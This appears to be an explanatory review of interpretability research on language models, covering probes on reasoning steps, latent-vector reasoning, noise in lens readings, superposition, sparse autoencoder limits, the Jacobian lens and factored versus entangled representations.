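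Sun and colleagues found moderate evidence that the model uses some of this structure. They averaged the activations of correct solutions at each step and pushed the model back towards that average whenever it strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, with almost no change on shorter ones. In another test, they pushed activations towards or away from those that precede a final answer, which made the reasoning shorter or longer. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by about one percentage point, and strong ones sent the model into loops. This is some evidence that the model uses a representation of being nearly finished, but it doesn't show that the model uses a representation of being on a particular step, such as step 3.

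Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied which written steps matter when five reasoning models solve maths problems that they usually get wrong without reasoning. They treated each sentence as a step and removed steps one at a time, leaving a step out only if the model still got the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened reasoning remained fairly natural for the model. Between 18% and 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and problem set. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish these steps from steps that had shown little influence on later ones.

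The probe was at least 80% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, even though it saw only the step itself and the text before it. Nikankin and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to judge each step from the text, was at most about 60% accurate.
- Classifiers trained on word counts or on general-purpose text representations did better than Gemini but worse than the probe, even when one of them could see the earlier steps.
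- The same probe lost 10 to 20 points when the model processed each step without the earlier ones.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about importance that the text doesn't reveal, but one of their results points to another explanation. When a second model read the first model's reasoning, a probe on the second model's activations predicted the first model's important steps just as well. The second model had only the text, so the text must contain the information, in a form that Gemini's untrained judgement missed. Gemini's judgement was also poor, since in all ten comparisons, removing steps in a random order left fewer steps than removing them by Gemini's ranking.

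The probe is also more complex than a simple read-out, since it has a hidden layer and combines activations from every layer of the model. Using any single layer worked less well. Nikankin and colleagues showed that the sentences matter by removing them, but they didn't edit the model's encoding of that importance. The importance is therefore decodable but not explicit in the sense used here.

Long reasoning can also change how a model represents the words in a problem. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen, on puzzles about stacking blocks. A disguised version of the puzzles keeps the rules but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "on top of" might become "craves". QwQ's accuracy fell from 96% to about a third with one set of replacement words,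 and ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 such sets.

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared a model's activations across vocabularies that use different words for the same actions, without training a probe. For each action word, they averaged the activations over 100-token stretches of many solutions, then subtracted the average for all the actions. If the model comes to treat "attack" as picking up a block, the vector for "attack" should become more similar to the vectors for the words that mean "pick up" in the other vocabularies. The similarity rose until about 7,000 tokens, then levelled off. At around the same point, the model typically stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans.

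There is no baseline from the text alone. In a related comparison, the base model that QwQ was built from, which had no reasoning training, developed nearly the same vectors when it read QwQ's solutions. The base model therefore already adapts to new word meanings when it has enough text. On this account, reasoning training adds the tendency to write that text.

The causal effects were small. Injecting vectors from late in successful solutions into an early part of new ones raised accuracy only slightly on average, though some vocabularies gained up to 10 points. In the first ten layers, random vectors helped too, perhaps because they weakened the words' misleading ordinary meanings. From layer 20 on, the real vectors did clearly better than random ones. Even at the most favourable layers, subtracting the vectors lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. Kharlapenko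 and colleagues also found that QwQ stayed reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced all the action words' activations in part of the text. The adapted vectors evidently help, but the model doesn't depend on them much, probably because it can recover the meanings from other parts of what it has written.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models feed vectors back into the network instead of written tokens. This leaves no written steps to compare the activations with, so researchers can look for intermediate values only in the vectors.

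The small model in Liang and Pan's study of arithmetic modulo 50 is of this kind. Its training method, CODI, trains one network both to write out the steps and to produce a fixed number of vectors in their place. It pulls the network's activations just before the answer in the vector version towards those in the written version. Both intermediate values were readable in three-step problems, as was the single intermediate value in two-step problems.

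On problems with four or more steps, including those with 31, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable from the model's vectors. Giving the model up to 20 vectors instead of six didn't reliably make earlier values readable. The model was trained to imitate a version of itself that writes every step, but its vectors don't contain a matching sequence of results.

According to Liang and Pan, the model often doesn't need the earlier values. Each step multiplies the current value by a new input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the input is 10, a current value of 3 gives 31, and a current value of 8 gives 81, which also leaves 31. Ten values give 31, and after this step it no longer matters which of them the model had. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values like this. A model can therefore often get the answer from the last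 few inputs and a rough summary of what came before.

If the explanation is right, the late values should be harder to maintain when no step merges different values into one. With a prime modulus such as 41, every step can be reversed, so no values merge and the answer depends on the whole history. Accuracy on long problems dropped sharply with prime moduli, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many steps merged values.

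A model may have computed a value even if we can't read it from the model's internal states. In problems with four or more steps, patching in vectors from a correct run still recovered some of the accuracy lost by corrupting an early input. It generally recovered more when the corrupted input came later. This is more consistent with the vectors holding a partial summary of the results than a complete list.

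Results from larger models are a further reason for caution. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*) studied vector-based reasoning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map to predict, from the vectors, the activations a model has at the end of each written step, and the predictions matched the activations well. They describe the vectors as compressed but faithful encodings of the steps.

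Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers. Swapping in another problem's vectors changed 2.5%, whereas swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits to an early vector changed more answers than removing every vector did, 21.5% or 24.1% depending on the method. But Chang and colleagues chose those edits to push the model towards a particular answer, so the results show that the vectors can influence the answer, not that the answer normally depends on the steps encoded in them.

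## Noise in the representations and in the tools that read them

A model that processes "(3 + 4) * 2 =" twice computes the same activations both times, apart from tiny rounding differences that depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Language models use random numbers only after the forward pass, to choose the next token from among the high-scoring candidates. When researchers call a reading of the activations noisy, they mean that it varies for reasons unrelated to the property they want to read, not that the activations are random.

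Suppose a probe for the value of the bracket gives 7.6 instead of 7. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- Tool error: the probe's direction is slightly off, because the researcher fitted it to a limited number of examples.
- Interference: the direction is right, but other features of the text overlap with it and add to the reading.
- Context variation: the model encodes the value differently in this text than in the examples used to train the probe.
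- Competing candidates: the model hasn't settled on 7 and also gives some weight to 8.

### Telling the four apart

Researchers can check for tool error by reading the same activation with a second tool, or with the same tool fitted to other examples. Because the activation is the same, any difference must come from the tools. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares how well the logit lens and the Jacobian lens find tokens that the language model Minerva-7B suppresses in its answers. The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by a matrix for that layer's average effect on later output before applying the unembedding. In the early layers, six prompts showed such a token only with the Jacobian lens and four only with the logit lens, and the paper treats this two-way disagreement as a sign of noise. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, all four disagreements favoured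 the Jacobian lens, which the paper counts as a real advantage. This is weak evidence, because if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either lens, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time.

Agreement between tools is also less informative than disagreement, because two probes trained on the same kind of example can share a mistake.

Researchers can detect interference by changing another feature of the text while keeping the property fixed. If they know the directions for both, they can predict the effect by multiplying the change in the other feature's strength by the dot product of the two directions.

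To test whether a representation varies with context, researchers can fit a new read-out in the new context and check whether it works where the old one failed, as with truth probes. If unrelated features are balanced between the two classes, a difference of means gives a cleaner comparison than a fitted probe, because a fitted probe also learns to cancel the interference common in its training texts.

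Competing candidates are the hardest to identify. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the Jacobian lens showed "forty" at intermediate layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The model may have been unsure of the count. But neighbouring numbers also tend to have similar encodings, so interference between these related features might produce readings for 39 and 41 even if the model had settled on 40.

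One could test these explanations by writing "40" in the text, so that the model has no reason to be uncertain. If 39 and 41 still appear, their encodings overlap with that of 40. If they appear only when the model has to count, they are probably real candidates for its answer. Stronger evidence would be that a high reading for 41 predicts an answer of 41. Real uncertainty is plausible because the task is hard. In the larger Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number matched the true line width 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how the instruction was worded.

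Models don't always keep several candidates open. The same paper tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", by replacing the token vector for a country with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement didn't use the lens, so the result can't be an artefact of it. An even mixture also usually ended up near one of the two countries, and the sentence affected which one. Numbers may behave differently, because 39 is nearly right when the answer is 40, but no country is halfway between two others.

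### Overlapping directions

A model has to accept some interference if it stores more features than it has dimensions, because a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature strengths x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

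x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the features, Wᵀ reads them back, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when many were active at once. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Directions to neighbouring corners have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If a single feature is active with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 brings all the false readings to zero or below, so only the true one remains after ReLU. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 before b is added, while the inactive feature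 between them has the largest reading, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

Large models have far more dimensions in which to represent features. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64, or 0.016, when d is 4,096. If k other features are active with strength 1, their contributions to a reading are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel and the total is typically about √k/64 in size. The largest of N such readings is roughly √(2 ln N) times as big. For N = 100,000, this formula gives a factor of 4.8, which is a slight overestimate.

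| Active features | Typical interference on one reading | Largest false reading among 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 1.5 |

An active feature gives a reading of about 1. When 25 features are active, a researcher could find them by checking all 100,000 candidates, because no inactive feature gives a reading close to 1.

With 400 active features, testing for one concept named in advance is much more reliable than searching all 100,000 candidates. Suppose a researcher counts a feature as present if it reads above 0.5. For one named concept, she will be right about 95% of the time, whether or not it is present. If she applies the same cut-off to all 100,000 candidates, she will correctly detect about 380 of the 400 active features, but she will also count about 5,500 inactive ones as present. The readings are equally noisy in both cases, but the search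 produces more false detections because it tests many more inactive features.

Naming the concept also lets her compare many texts that contain it with many that don't. If the other features vary independently from text to text, averaging 100 readings reduces the typical interference from 0.31 to 0.03. This is one reason a probe can reliably find a property that never appears near the top of a lens's list.

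This calculation assumes that features point in random directions and are equally strong, and neither is true of real models. The networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tended to put features that occur together at right angles, which reduces interference. But the encodings of 39 and 40 probably overlap much more than two random directions would. The calculation shows how the problem grows with the number of active features and candidates, but it can't give an error rate for a particular model.

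Every active feature also interferes with the readings, including those the tool can't name. *Verbalizable Representations* estimates that about 25 of the Jacobian lens's directions are active at a time in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. If 25 features of strength 1 make up a tenth of an activation's squared length, the total squared length is 250, and the typical interference is √250/64, or about 0.25. Two or three of 100,000 absent candidates would then read above 1. On these assumptions, a list of top words would be mostly right but contain a few false entries.

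### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If activations are sums of overlapping features, one could try to recover the features from the activations alone, without naming any in advance. Sparse autoencoders attempt this. An autoencoder of this kind describes an activation h as

h = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

where c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, each fᵢ is a strength that can't be negative, and e is the error, which is whatever the rest fails to reproduce. A small network computes the strengths from h. Training adjusts this network and the directions to minimize the average of

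|e|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes large strengths, so most of them end up at zero. There may be tens of thousands or millions of directions, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active for any one token.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength even when it has found exactly the right direction. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength 1. The estimated strength f that minimizes (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9. Some later designs avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

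The reconstruction error is usually substantial. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

Researchers test how much the error matters to the model by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and letting the forward pass continue. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the error evidently contained a good deal of information that later layers use.

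If an autoencoder's reconstruction error were random, a better autoencoder could do little about it. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same pieces of text poorly as smaller ones did. So the error is structured, but this doesn't prove that it consists of undiscovered features, because an autoencoder that reported every feature's strength as 0.9 instead of 1 would also produce a predictable error.

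The unpredictable half is harder to explain. According to Engels and colleagues, it contains fewer features that a larger autoencoder would find, but it damages the model's predictions in proportion to its size. It may come from the autoencoder's errors in computing feature strengths, or from information that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has raised doubts about the part of a model's activations that autoencoders do explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights to those trained on trained models. The two often had similar reconstruction measures and similar automated scores for how easily their features can be described. Random networks still preserve which token they received, so an autoencoder can find features such as "this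 token is a comma". A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute a feature.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers from which training starts. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. These differences are entirely tool error, because the model, its activations and the training data were the same. This error can be reduced. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs, where 1 means identical. An average similarity isn't directly comparable with a share of matching features, so it is unclear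 how much of the difference between these results is real improvement.

Even consistent features might be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, versions with some of the learned parts frozen at random values scored almost as high for interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 versus 0.90). When there are many more directions than dimensions, many combinations of directions can produce roughly the same activation, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the combination the model uses.

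Some of these features may still correspond to something the model uses, but showing this requires a causal intervention on each one. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects autoencoders to be noisier than the Jacobian lens and to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones.

### What the Jacobian lens can't name

The Jacobian lens needs no training in the usual sense, since its matrices come from the model's own weights. The default version averages over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that 10 texts are enough for it to beat the logit lens at finding known intermediate values, and that more texts help only modestly. A shortage of data is therefore probably not the main source of its errors. The more serious limits come from the lens's design, so more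 data wouldn't remove them.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives lists of words that nobody can interpret. The paper leaves open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they are too far from the output for the lens to read what they contain. The experiment with mixed countries suggests that something in the model does change about a third of the way through. But early layers aren't empty in every model, since the linear read-out of athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B worked after only about seven of its 32 layers. Pythia is much smaller and older than Claude, so this result doesn't show whether Claude's early layers are empty.

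The lens can also show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, appears as two separate words. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Readers can often work out what such fragments mean, but they have to guess more when the list is more fragmentary.

The paper tests a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word, and the word's direction came from the average activation just before the word would appear. On 126 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens did much worse as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early. A small set of irrelevant words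 also kept appearing at the top of its lists until the researchers removed them from its vocabulary.

A lens's results therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens. The lens showed tokens that mean "what does this mean" on puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous sentences. Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, though Nanda notes that such pushes may simply disrupt the model. An English-language model might represent the same thing without a token for it.

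Related words cause the opposite problem, because one concept can produce many entries. After Claude read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After it had read several animal names, the lens showed dozens more that hadn't yet appeared in the list. The model was probably representing the category, and the lens displayed it as a collection of words. For this reason, Dehaene and colleagues suspect that the figure of about 25 active concepts is too high. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were visible at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

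When the list contains a word that is in neither the text nor the answer, that word may be an intermediate value, a neighbour of one, or an error, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

### How often the lens is wrong

Nobody seems to have measured how often the Jacobian lens gives a false reading in ordinary use. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that most lists from the middle layers make sense but some don't, and it doesn't include a systematic study of these failures. The failures could come from the averaging, from concepts without a single-token name, or from real content that the researchers didn't recognize.

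Nanda calls the averaging "a crude approach". He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, partly because of the method and partly because people will misread its lists. He would use the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, and other methods to check those explanations.

He also expects errors to harm interventions more than readings. Suppose a concept has strength 1 along a direction d, and the lens's direction has a dot product of 0.8 with d. The lens still reads 0.8, which is enough to detect the concept. But removing everything along the lens's direction leaves 0.36 of the concept and adds an unrelated component of size 0.48. If the model's answer doesn't change, enough of the concept may remain to produce it, and if the answer does change, the unrelated component may be the cause.

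Replications have had mixed results. Nanda's team used 25 texts to build the lens for Qwen. They reproduced some of the results that *Verbalizable Representations* reports for Claude, and found a weak effect when swapping the item the model was about to name. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says the team may have made mistakes or Qwen may be less capable than Claude.

The result on questions that chain two facts was ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself worked better at every point. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. Editing "France" would then partly edit "Paris" too. But in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, as we should expect if the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

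An informal test on GPT-2 went worse for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens was better at all 11 layers tested on the small version of GPT-2, and on the medium version it was better at 22 of 23 layers and tied at the other. But the test mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would predict next, which the Jacobian lens isn't meant to do. If a model computes 7 on the way to 14, a lens that shows the 7 will score worse on this test than one that shows the 14. The Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at matching Claude's next-token predictions in most layers.

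A second GPT-2 test is more relevant because it measured how well each lens predicted the next five tokens, which should favour a lens built from effects on later text. The Jacobian lens again did worse, and in the larger model the gap grew for tokens further ahead. This is evidence against the lens, at least for very small models. But the test still measured only text prediction, and nobody looked for intermediate values in these models. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct.

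The GPT-2 test also showed that a lens can score well without detecting anything. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix made it win at 7 of the 11 layers. Across 60 prompts, however, the altered lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a good guess, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly whatever the activation contains. One safeguard is to check that the lens's token lists change when the text changes.

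### What averaging favours

The averaging behind the Jacobian lens doesn't treat all directions equally. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which ones it favours. Take a small push along a direction v at some layer. It changes the final layer at each later token position, in each text. If J is the lens's matrix, which averages all these effects, then

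|Jv| = a × ρτ × ρc

The factor a is the average size of the effect. The other two factors, ρτ and ρc, lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the effect remains after averaging. ρτ is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token position, and lower if it keeps changing direction. ρc is 1 if the effect is the same in different texts.

Suppose a push along one direction changes the output by 1 in half of all texts and by −1 in the other half. The effect is strong every time, but it averages to zero, so the lens misses it. The lens does detect a second direction that always changes the output by 0.5, even though its effect is weaker. The lens is therefore better at detecting information that the model uses in the same way almost everywhere, such as the topic of a passage. It tends to miss information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, and information whose effect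 depends on the context.

None of the three factors depends on how much a direction contributes to the variation in activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain an arbitrarily large or small share of that variation. This fits the finding that the lens's directions account for at most 10% of the variation in Claude. We therefore can't judge from this small share whether these directions are important.

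The formula follows from the definition of the lens, but experiments are needed to determine whether it explains readings from real language models. So far, Ostrow and colleagues have tested their predictions only on two-layer transformers that learned to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. The researchers could control how long a variable's state lasted, how fast it moved around the ring and how consistently the tokens revealed it.

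When the variables differed in how long their states lasted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in speed, it did so in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results were noisier when the variables differed in consistency, and some of the lens's directions then tracked other things, such as whether the current token revealed the hidden states.

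Ostrow and colleagues also suggest replacing the lens's plain average over later positions with a weighted average that picks out effects which alternate at a chosen rate. In the small transformers, this brought out the faster-moving variables. In real models, it might help with grammar, where the relevant information changes with every word.

The theory suggests that the lens could miss intermediate values in arithmetic. A larger value for the bracket makes the answer larger in "(3 + 4) * 2" but smaller in "20 − (3 + 4)", so these effects would partly cancel in the average. In both cases, the model would say "7" if asked for the bracket's value. The lens can detect the 7 if the model encodes it in a form that also prepares it to say "7". If later layers use a form that serves only the calculation, the lens could miss the 7 even though the answer depends on it.

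## Whether representations separate into independent parts

Even a perfect reading of the bracket's value, 7, from a model's activation on "(3 + 4) * 2 =" would leave the rest of the activation unexplained. The model must also use the multiplier, 2, which doesn't depend on the bracket's value. A researcher can change the 7 to an 8 without changing the 2 if the model encodes the two numbers separately, but not if it encodes "7, to be doubled" as a single item.

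### Parts and combinations

Suppose a model has to represent an object that is either red or blue and either square or round. A factored representation gives colour one direction, u, and shape another, w, at right angles to it:

h = c u + s w

Here c is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and s is 1 for round and −1 for square. Adding 2u turns a red object blue, whatever its shape. A joint representation instead gives each of the four combinations its own direction. The activation for a red circle is 1 along the "red circle" direction and 0 along the other three.

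Linear probes for colour and shape work equally well whether a model represents the two properties separately or represents each combination jointly. In the joint case, a probe for blue adds the readings for "blue square" and "blue circle". Successful probes therefore don't show that a model represents two properties separately.

Editing a representation can show whether it is joint or has separate directions for color and shape. In the joint representation, turning a red square blue means subtracting the "red square" direction and adding the "blue square" one. Applying the same edit to a red circle gives 1 along "red circle", 1 along "blue square" and −1 along "red square". The color and shape probes now output "blue" and "round", as if the edit had worked. But the value along "blue circle" is still 0, so a later layer that responds to blue circles would not respond.

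In an entangled representation, changing the encoding of one property also changes others that should be independent of it. Joint representations are prone to this because each direction represents a colour and a shape together.

Entanglement is different from superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. When two directions overlap only slightly, as random directions in a large model do, one can still change either feature with almost no effect on the other. The four directions for coloured shapes don't overlap, but colour and shape are still entangled because no single vector can be added to change the colour of every shape.

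### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Models also have to represent uncertainty. Suppose a text depends on two hidden switches, each on or off. The probabilities of the four combinations add up to 1, so describing them takes three numbers. If the switches are independent, two numbers are enough, because we only need the probability that each switch is on. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that both are on is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the other three probabilities follow in the same way.

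For parts whose hidden states have d₁, d₂, …, d_N dimensions, the two forms need this many dimensions:

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests which form transformers learn, using training data generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so the joint form needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored form needs 5 × 2 = 10. At each step, three of the processes emit one of three symbols and two emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols has its own token, which makes 432 tokens. The model receives only a token such as "347", and nothing in the data indicates that it stands for five symbols.

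The factored form loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that once the token is known, each process's state can be updated without reference to the others. If T(x) describes how the whole hidden state changes when token x appears, the condition is

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. The processes may still influence one another through the symbols they emit.

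Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to predict the next token in three kinds of data. In the first, the processes ran independently. In the second, each process in a chain depended on the symbols of those before it, which still satisfies the condition. In the third, noise broke the condition.

When the five processes were independent, a linear map could recover all their states from the residual stream. As with coloured shapes, this result is not enough to tell whether the model uses the factored or the joint form, so Shai and colleagues counted dimensions. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, 11 were enough, compared with the 10 predicted for the factored form and 135 for the joint form. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint form, but a model with 480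 gave similar results.

They also varied one process at a time, holding the symbols of the other four fixed, and recorded which dimensions the activations used. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12. The two numbers would match if the subspaces were at right angles, so the separation is close but imperfect. The separation begins in the token vectors, before the first layer, where the model has already learned to split each token into its five symbols. The chain of dependent processes also led to a factored representation.

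These are measurements of geometry. The evidence would be more direct if editing the state of one process left the model's predictions about the other four unchanged.

### When separate records lose information

Suppose two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but agree 90% of the time. A factored record contains only the two separate probabilities, both 0.5, which imply that all four combinations have a probability of 0.25. In fact 00 and 11 each have a probability of 0.45, and 01 and 10 each have 0.05. The loss in bits is

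0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53

The factored record gives the correct probability for each bit alone, but not for one bit given the other. If the first bit turns out to be 1, the joint record gives a 90% chance that the second is also 1, but the factored record still gives 50%.

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) measures a loss of this kind for observers identifying one hidden variable from a series of observations. One observer tracks all the variables jointly, and the other keeps a separate belief about each. The gap between them grew with the number of interacting variables and the number of observations. In some runs, more evidence made the second observer more confident in a wrong answer. Fully trained recurrent networks matched the joint observer, while networks in which only the final read-out was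 trained did no better than the observer with separate beliefs. So training can overcome the loss, at least when the target is the joint observer's belief, as it was here.

Noise causes a similar loss in Shai and colleagues' third kind of data, where a random token replaces the real one with probability ε. A token that fits the model's predictions for four of the processes is probably real, so the model should give it more weight as evidence about the fifth. The correct belief about the fifth process therefore depends on the other four, and a factored representation can't capture that dependence.

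The transformers still went through a factored stage. At every noise level, their activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded into more dimensions as the transformers recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, even when it makes predictions worse.

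A less specific explanation is that the network first learns whatever reduces error most, which in this data happens to be the factored form. Networks often learn such directions before finer corrections, and the separate state of each process is probably more useful than the correlations between processes. In the experiment with independent processes, the number of dimensions even fell below ten before it settled. A network that added useful dimensions one at a time would also pass through a stage with about ten.

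### From small models to large ones

Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under even more pressure to factor, because the joint form grows quickly. Ten parts with three states each would need 59,048 dimensions, more than a residual stream is likely to have, while the factored form would need 20. This is a good argument that no language model represents everything it tracks in one joint form. But it doesn't follow that a model factors everything. It could keep a few closely related parts in joint form, ignore others, or use rules that work only in common situations.

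The synthetic data is also unusually favourable to factoring. It has exactly five parts, all active at every step, and each token carries information about all five. In ordinary text, the parts of a situation change from sentence to sentence, and most of them depend on one another. If a novel mentions a character's job, the reader learns something about her income, education and probable age. Shai and colleagues could compare a model's activations with the correct factored form, but nobody can write down that form for ordinary text. Their experiments show that next-token training can produce factored representations without labels for the parts, but not how often it does so in language.

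### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce disorderly representations even when a network performs perfectly. Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. Since these coordinates are the network's only input, a single picture can show what a neuron does across every possible input.

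Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and converted it to a standard layered design. They gave a copy random weights and trained it by the usual method, gradient descent, until it drew the same skull. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final picture.

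Changing single weights showed the same contrast. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, these changes distort the picture in ways with no obvious meaning.

"Entangled" has roughly the meaning it has here. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a change to hair colour in a generated image also changes the plants in the background. "Fractured" adds that the network represents one idea several times, in disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. Either problem can occur without the other. Two formulas for the absolute value of x show this:

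y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x)

The formulas give the same results when k, a and b all equal 1. Changing k alters the slope of both sides of the V-shaped graph. The second formula is fractured because it stores the slope twice, as a and b, but it isn't entangled, because changing a affects only the right side.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks on only the right side of this graph, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one, and measured how much the left side deteriorated. It deteriorated much less in networks built by hand around a single slope than in networks trained from scratch. They found the same advantage for evolved networks that draw pictures. But the left side wouldn't deteriorate under the second formula either, because training on the right side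 never changes b. The forgetting is therefore evidence of entanglement rather than fracture. Fracture instead prevents the left side from benefiting from what the network learns on the right.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network looks disorderly only because they had examined individual neurons, in which case rotating the activation space would reveal orderly features. They tried another set of axes and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still produced incoherent pictures, while the evolved one produced meaningful variations.

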